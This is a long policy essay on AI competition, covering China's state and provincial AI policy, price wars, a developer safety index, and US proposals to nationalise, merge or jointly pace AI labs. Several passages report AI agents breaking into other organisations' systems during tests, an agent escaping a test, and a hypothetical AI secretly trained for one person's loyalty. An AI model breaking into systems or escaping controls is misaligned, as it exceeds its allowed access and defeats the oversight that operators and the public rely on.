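In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It did not detail how to get there, and the research group MacroPolo interprets the goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and other officials that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of specific uses, such as surveillance cameras and factory automation.

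A draft of China's current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, encouraged work on AI agents and robots and proposed to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. The draft also made a programme called AI Plus a top national priority. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the programme's target as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The target in the original government document, published in August 2025, is narrower and refers to how widely people use new smart devices, AI agents and similar products. In either version, the target differs from a Soviet plan target because no particular company has to meet it.

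The state also invests in AI companies through funds that usually buy minority stakes and leave the founders in control. Cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen offer "compute vouchers", which help companies pay for computing time (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *From Vouchers to Visas*, 2025).

The government's strongest control is over what reaches the public. Since 2023, developers have had to file public-facing AI models with regulators before launch, and reviewing a new model usually takes two to five months. A national standard calls for testing a model's answers with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that the Party's political goals remain central to its idea of safety, and that parts of this idea are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Other rules protect users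 in more familiar ways, such as a ban on AI partners for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers this ban and official work on standards that would limit how far AI agents can act on their own.

The review would miss some of the dangers that matter most for catastrophic risk. The registry records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates go unrecorded. It also leaves out military research and systems that companies use only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company could run the same kind of test without filing anything.

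### What the companies decide

The registry is still the best public record of who builds AI in China. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 entries up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led both the development and use of models every year since 2023. State bodies were much less prominent. China Mobile, a huge state-owned telephone company, had three models, and Tongji University had one for civil engineers. Qian calls the result a hybrid of planning and markets.

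Companies tend to build AI for the customers they already have. Alibaba focuses on shopping and Tencent on entertainment, while start-ups without an existing customer base choose a narrower field or build general models.

Chinese firms also hurry when a rival does well. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, registrations of services using existing models surged about three months later, and registrations of new models surged about six months later. Since the reviews take months, many companies must have started work soon after the release. Qian thinks this fits reports of firms rushing to use DeepSeek's model or compete with it. The rush resembles Google's reaction to ChatGPT, although some Chinese firms may also have wanted to please officials who were enthusiastic about DeepSeek.

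### Provinces and their champions

China's local leaders depend on the Party for promotion rather than on competitive elections, and economists often describe their careers as a tournament in which those with the best results move up. A 2005 study by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that the Party was more likely to promote provincial leaders whose economies had grown quickly. A 2012 study by Victor Shih and colleagues found no such effect in the Party's top ranks, where connections mattered more. Even if the second study is right, a mayor who believes that good results lead to promotion will still try to produce them.

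A successful AI company gives a mayor tax revenue and an achievement to report to his superiors, but only if it is in his city. He therefore has a reason not to share a laboratory with the next province, even though it would save money, because he would have to split the credit.

By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued AI policies following the 2017 national plan. Their targets for 2020 added up to an industry worth 429 billion yuan, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta, although the national target was 150 billion. Sichuan's target was twice Beijing's, even though Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies. The targets resemble the inflated harvest claims of the Great Leap Forward, but the state seized grain on the basis of those claims, whereas the AI targets were only forecasts.

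Local governments now compete for AI companies by offering cash. Between 2023 and 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000). MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, so a reward of this size could influence where a company settles. Qian warns that companies may be filing some models mainly to collect the money. Five comparatively rich provinces account for over 80 percent of the models in the registry.

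*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) points out that Anhui province's AI plan openly gives regional competition as the reason for its investments. It adds that provinces sometimes back companies in other provinces.

Subsidies like these can start price wars. Suppose a chatbot costs a company 10 yuan per customer to run, and its city pays 3 of them. The company can then charge 7 yuan, and an unsubsidised competitor in the next province has to close or ask its own government for help. If that government also pays 3 yuan, both companies will charge 7, and neither province will have gained on the other. This is what Kornai called a soft budget constraint, except that local governments cover the losses instead of a ministry. The country ends up paying several times for similar products. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) lists "destructive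 competition among sub-national governments" among China's economic problems, though it also credits the country with building several competitive high-tech industries.

It is less clear that provincial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a divided pool of resources would suggest that it does. A frontier model needs a huge number of chips working together, and American export controls have left China short of advanced chips. If thirty provinces each insist on a share, none may have enough. The rivalry would then waste money and delay AGI, much as rivalry between Soviet design bureaus delayed the Soviet Moon program.

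A mayor might also protect a favored local firm from inspectors, which would be more worrying. This is a guess, because research on local AI policy has mostly covered money and waste.

### The campaign against "involution"

Chinese commentators call this sort of competition *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning a contest in which everyone works harder and spends more without becoming more productive. They use the word for price wars in AI, cars, solar panels and food delivery.

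ByteDance, which owns TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Another round of price cuts began in May 2026, when DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on its best model permanent. Xiaomi cut the price of one of its models by 99 percent, Tencent cut one by nearly 70 percent, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 model, according to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026).

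Local subsidies can't explain all of this. ByteDance and Tencent are rich enough to pay for their own price wars, and the analysts Jiang cites also mention falling costs and how little Chinese models differ in ability, which leads customers to choose the cheaper model.

The central government has been trying to stop such price wars. In February 2026, the market regulator summoned Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other internet companies and told them to rein in the promotions driving the price wars, according to the Greek news report *China calls on Alibaba and other platforms to stop the "price war"* (Newsit, 2026). The new round of AI price cuts began three months later.

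Carmakers had resisted just as stubbornly. Regulators summoned them on 14 January and threatened severe penalties, but The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026) reported that nearly all of the ten biggest had started promotions by mid-month. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reported that in September the market regulator was still promising to investigate firms that sold too cheaply.

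Despite its power over companies, the Chinese government has so far failed to make them stop discounting. It could surely do more, since it stopped Ant's share sale in a day. But it also wants jobs, cheap AI for its factories and companies that can compete abroad, and a harsh crackdown could threaten all three. State direction and intense domestic rivalry can evidently coexist for years, even when the state dislikes the rivalry.

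Ending the price war might not make AI safer. A price war leaves even the winner with thin profits, which should weaken the contest for commercial leadership that drives the labs in Gan's model. It also leaves companies less money for chips, though they may cut safety teams first. If the government stopped firms from cutting prices, they would have to compete in some other way, as New York's garages did by passing dirty cars. The Chinese regulator wants companies to compete on quality and efficiency instead. For carmakers that probably means making better cars, but for AI developers it could mean releasing a more capable model before anyone else.

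### AGI or useful products?

The danger of AI competition in China depends a good deal on what the country's companies and leaders are aiming for, because a contest to sell cheap chatbots is much less alarming than a race to AGI.

Qian thinks only a minority of China's AI developers are interested in AGI. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have talked about it publicly, but most leading developers have registered products with an obvious market, such as virtual hosts for online shopping broadcasts. The government's priorities look similar, since its most prominent AI target is for how widely people use the technology. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati sums up the new plan's aims as self-reliance and diffusion, meaning that China should make its own AI and use it everywhere.

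Registered products are weak evidence about long-term goals, though. The registry covers services for the public, and a laboratory working towards AGI may not offer any. Alibaba's entries look like those of a shopping company, yet Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal. American developers also sell ordinary products to pay for their research.

The five-year plan is similarly ambiguous. It mentions exploring paths to AGI, a fairly weak commitment, in a list with several other technologies. But its inclusion means the government doesn't object to the goal, and companies can pursue AGI with official approval.

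A major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk of people losing control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Officials who share this view have little reason to hurry towards AGI, but also little reason to prepare for it, which could leave them unprepared if a company they fund builds AGI earlier than expected.

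Most plausibly, the government cares mainly about applications, while a few companies want AGI and nobody is stopping them. The shortage of chips may partly explain the government's preference. Whatever its economic system, a country that can't win the race to the most capable model has good reason to compete on price and usefulness. The government might change its priorities if the shortage ended.

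### How the developers score on safety

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. An A is worth 4 points and an F none. The table gives overall scores and the grades in three of the areas. "Current harms" covers tests of the models' behaviour and the companies' record of incidents, "safety frameworks" covers published plans for managing risk, and "existential safety" covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds people.

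| Developer | Owner's country | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
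| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which operate in the same country under much the same laws, is almost twice as large. Mistral, which came last, is a private company in the European Union, where AI law is comparatively strict. If the economic system determined how careful a developer is, the companies within each system would be more alike.

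The scores also depend heavily on what companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators measure openness, and some of these favour Western firms. Companies score higher on one if they report to a scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. They score higher on another if they answer the institute's questionnaire, which Z.ai did but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce such bias, but acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. The Chinese firms do relatively better on current harms, where the scores rely more on tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta and xAI in that area.

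None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and it describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". This is roughly what one would expect when firms follow rules set by the state. This arrangement may work well for harms the government already worries about, such as forbidden content, and badly for those it considers remote.

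The American firms Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. The Chinese companies had not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute says it created the index partly because competition may reward profits over safety, and the weakened and dropped promises are the clearest sign of that in its findings.

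A high score does not guarantee safe conduct. Within two months after the deadline for evidence, the public learned that agents from both of the top two companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The reviewers could not have considered this.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tests the models themselves for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. *10 key insights*, an early summary of its results, reported that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low-risk, while the risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models had spiked early and then declined. An American and a Chinese organisation using different methods both rated OpenAI and Anthropic well, so the ranking is less likely to merely reflect Western bias.

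Even so, the difference could have several causes other than the economic system. Anthropic and OpenAI have more money than the Chinese start-ups, and their models are more capable, so they have more dangerous abilities to test for. Both also employ many people who joined out of worry about AI. Xiaomi and DeepSeek sell their models very cheaply, which may leave less money for safety work. Chinese developers also work in a market, so their low scores are weak evidence against planning, just as xAI's low scores are weak evidence against capitalism.

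Safety practice can also change while the economic system stays the same. Between September and late October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and that Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. China's AI regulator had also begun to warn about loss of control.

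## Merging or restraining AI firms in a market economy

If competition between firms makes AI development dangerous, a country could try to reduce the danger without planning its whole economy. The United States could take over its frontier AI developers without taking over farms or carmakers. It could also let the developers merge, or make them all follow the same safety rules. Each option would remove only some of the reasons developers rush.

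### Nationalising the developers

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over the existing companies and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, in his account, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ackerman calls it nihilism to keep building AI.

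Ackerman's reading of the bill is harsh, because a threshold for blocking a release is not permission to cause smaller accidents. His point about the researcher is stronger, but it applies to governments too. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working after they learned that Germany had no bomb.

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in The Business Times in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, summarises their case before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it can power a city or destroy one. They also fear that a handful of companies will turn their wealth into political power. They think the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data used to train the models.

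Only the first of these arguments is about catastrophe. The comparison with nuclear weapons is a better argument for controlling who can use AI than for expecting a state to develop it patiently. State control kept companies from selling bombs to anyone who could pay, but it didn't stop governments from racing each other to build them.

Khanna objects that a government can restrict access to uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to universities and to anyone who downloads a Chinese model. This is true of finished models, but training a new frontier model takes data centres full of chips, which are hard to hide. Khanna accepts that the nuclear comparison partly works for the most capable models. He sees much less reason to nationalise chip factories or the thousands of start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

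He expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and less capable, though possibly safer. People who fear haste would see the slower pace as a reason to nationalise. Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, considers it one of the main dangers, because the United States might fall behind other countries. He also warns that a government that owned AI could use it to censor people. He would address worries about AI through broad taxes and general regulation instead.

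Thierer also expects that companies under state control would compete for the favour of officials. If the government bought OpenAI and Anthropic but ran them as separate laboratories, their directors could fight over government money much as Korolev and Chelomey did. Nationalisation removes the shareholders' demand for profit, but it ends domestic rivalry only if the government also merges the laboratories or stops rewarding whichever one finishes first. Competition with the foreign rival would continue in either case.

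The effect of nationalising AI companies also depends on who would be in charge. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had supported one. Nationalising the companies at that point would have put them under a president who was less willing to slow down than their chief executives said they were.

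Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalizing the companies only if they lose investors' support. Like Lovely, they think founders who had meant to resist market incentives gave in to them. A public laboratory would be free of those incentives. But without a rescue, a bankrupt company would drop out of the race, so rescuing it would reduce racing only if the new managers were cautious enough to make their private competitors more careful too.

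### Buying a share

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the proposal, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

Governments are more likely to take smaller stakes in AI firms. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, government contracts and shareholdings. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving 5 percent of the company to the US government, which already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has had public support.

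The effect of state ownership on racing would depend on which companies the state owned. Suppose $100 billion of value moves from Anthropic to OpenAI because OpenAI launches first. A government that owned half of both companies would gain $50 billion and lose $50 billion, so it would have no financial reason to want either to hurry. If it owned 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing else, it would gain $5 billion. Equal stakes in every developer would therefore weaken competition for customers, while a stake in only one would give the government a financial reason to favour that company.

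Kalash worries that a government might go easy on a company it partly owned. He would put the shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes, keep the companies subject to the ordinary laws on liability and competition, and rule out automatic rescues. These precautions make sense, but a shareholder without votes can't tell a company to slow down, so the safest form of part-ownership would give the public a share of the profits without removing any of the companies' reasons to rush.

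A government with voting power in an AI firm might not use it for safety. Thierer cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, an example of what Kornai would have called a soft budget constraint.

### One national project

The government could go further and merge the developers into a single project. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, first published by the research organisation Forethought in December 2024, argues that this would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and the government could instead limit racing by regulating separate companies. Separate companies also sometimes compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems and publishing safety research to appear more responsible.

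The effect on the foreign race depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is 12 months ahead of China. It could then spend up to 12 months on safety before the most dangerous step and still come first. If pooling all its chips added six months to that lead, it would have 18 months. But China might pool its own chips in response, and the lead would shrink back to 12 months, or less if China was better at centralising.

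Forethought also thinks bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the American project down. China might try harder to steal its models, or blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Even a long lead might go unused, because a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Qian also found no one in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough.

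A single project would also be harder to check from outside. At present, if OpenAI does something reckless, experts at other companies can understand what happened and have a reason to expose it. In a national project, nearly everyone with the expertise to do this would have the same employer. Forethought's most alarming example is an AI secretly trained to be loyal to one person, which would be more likely to go unnoticed with fewer independent experts looking.

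The project would also have no Western competitor and would work closely with the president. Forethought fears that this could help a small group seize power permanently. The government could limit the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it could later withdraw that permission, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its best systems to survive.

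Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. It bases this partly on its belief that governments could fairly easily regulate a race between separate companies. Two years later the US government was still relying on voluntary promises, so this part of the argument looks weaker than it did.

Supporters of a single project reply that every extra developer is another chance for something to go wrong. If three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for one company. This is a fair point as long as the national project is as careful as each company. A national project with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe would be worse than all three together. The chances also aren't really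 independent, since one company could discover a reliable way to make AGI safe and share it with the rest.

A narrower proposal would give the national project only the first and most expensive stage of training, and private companies would compete to turn its models into products. This would end the race to train the biggest model while limiting what the project could do with its power. But the companies could still race in the later stages, which include the trial-and-error training that OpenAI paused in 2026.

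### Letting the companies merge

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined their AI work in one private company, none of them would have to launch early to avoid losing customers to the others. The merged company would also bear the losses that a disaster at one laboratory now imposes on the other two.

The merged company would still seek profit. Each month of delay would postpone its income, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who owned no shares in it. Choi and colleagues' monopolist releases its system too early for this reason. The merged company might have more money for safety research, because monopolies can charge high prices, but its shareholders could take the money as dividends instead. It would also still face the same Chinese rivals.

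A partial merger might do little to reduce racing. Alberto thinks two American companies already dominate the frontier, and two well-matched competitors can put each other under great pressure, as Airbus and Boeing did before the 737 MAX crashes. High profits would also attract new developers. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, one of the few companies trying to build AGI, and OpenAI was founded within two years.

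OpenAI's 2018 charter promised a kind of voluntary merger. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board reportedly asked Anthropic about combining the two companies, and Amodei declined. American law would also be an obstacle to merging the leading developers today, because it prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

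### One rule for every company

A rule that binds every company lets them keep competing without putting cautious ones at a disadvantage. In the hypothetical example from the case against competition, a laboratory spent a million dollars on speed instead of safety testing because the money might decide which of two rivals launched first. If the law required both companies to run the tests, neither could get ahead by skipping them, and each would avoid the $1.5 million in lawsuits and lost customers that the tests would prevent.

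A rule restraining AI companies would not remove their desire for profit, and they would still try to be first in every way it didn't cover. If it limited the computing power they could use for training, they might compete harder for researchers who could do more with less. Foreign developers would gain time unless they followed a similar rule.

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Thierer gives a historical reason for that suspicion, citing the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators tend to confuse the public interest with the interests of the companies they supervise. Kahn later ran the agency that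 controlled American air fares and routes, decided that it couldn't be reformed, and helped abolish it.

Rules that favour established companies would reduce the number of companies in the AI race, but they would also make AI more expensive and keep out newcomers with good ideas. The established companies would still hurry to beat each other unless the rules also slowed them down.

### What competition law allows

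Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In the United States, such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including simple agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause might fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

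In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. They describe four versions, and Felstead explains how the legal risk differs between them.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
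|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little, because each developer decides alone |
| Joint agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, because a court might find the agreement automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every developer | Lower, though one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Law | The law requires it | Very little |

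A voluntary pause is the weakest kind, since a developer that pauses alone may lose its customers. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more likely to last, but they would also help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

Safety may not be a good enough defence in an antitrust case. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

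Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are therefore legal. The article also explains why officials are wary, using the case of European carmakers that worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies with permission to coordinate on safety could likewise agree to do as little as possible.

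American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for one while lobbying for new regulations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

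Both men may be right, because discussing dangers is very different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that competitors can probably share technical warnings, as a 2014 government statement allowed them to do for cyberattacks. Joint decisions about release dates or the pace of development are legally much riskier, so the law discourages the kind of agreement that would let companies slow down.

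### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposes slowing AI development in three steps. In the first, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says these limits could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments, backed by inspections.

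According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He also wanted tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, to protect the lead that a slowdown would use up.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address dangers inside the companies, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

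Evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, but they could make a later agreement easier to keep by giving each company some assurance that the others had stopped. In a stag hunt, that assurance can be enough for the players to cooperate. The agreement would do most to reduce racing between American firms, but no company has committed to it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the firms' ranking would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

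Just over a week after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying customers. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't merely say similar things in public. Even a weak case could make the companies' lawyers more wary of further joint statements.

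AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". The race between countries also continued. Alberto reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back.

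The cluster of American flagship releases in November came only two months after the essay. The companies might have released the models even earlier without the essay, but there was no obvious slowdown.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. He also defends his company's strategy of a "race to the top", in which it adopts a responsible practice and pressures others to follow. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice.

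The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this tactic but not the strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, and that its racing encourages others to race. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low. If he is right, competition can improve safety practices and still make the whole industry more dangerous.

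### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document.

Each company promised four layers of protection. It will monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will then read the reports and make sure that managers fix any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

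The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then.

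None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the accord does not change the rivalry between firms, the desire for profit or the contest with China. It could still help people catch some mistakes made in a hurry. For example, an auditor might notice a badly configured test before an AI agent escapes from it. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, so competitors may never learn whether the company has kept its promises, and each may suspect the others of cutting corners.

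The accord may matter less than the government's use of existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. Its report is due in early February 2027. Stricter liability would make ordinary accidents more expensive for every company without requiring an agreement among them. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.
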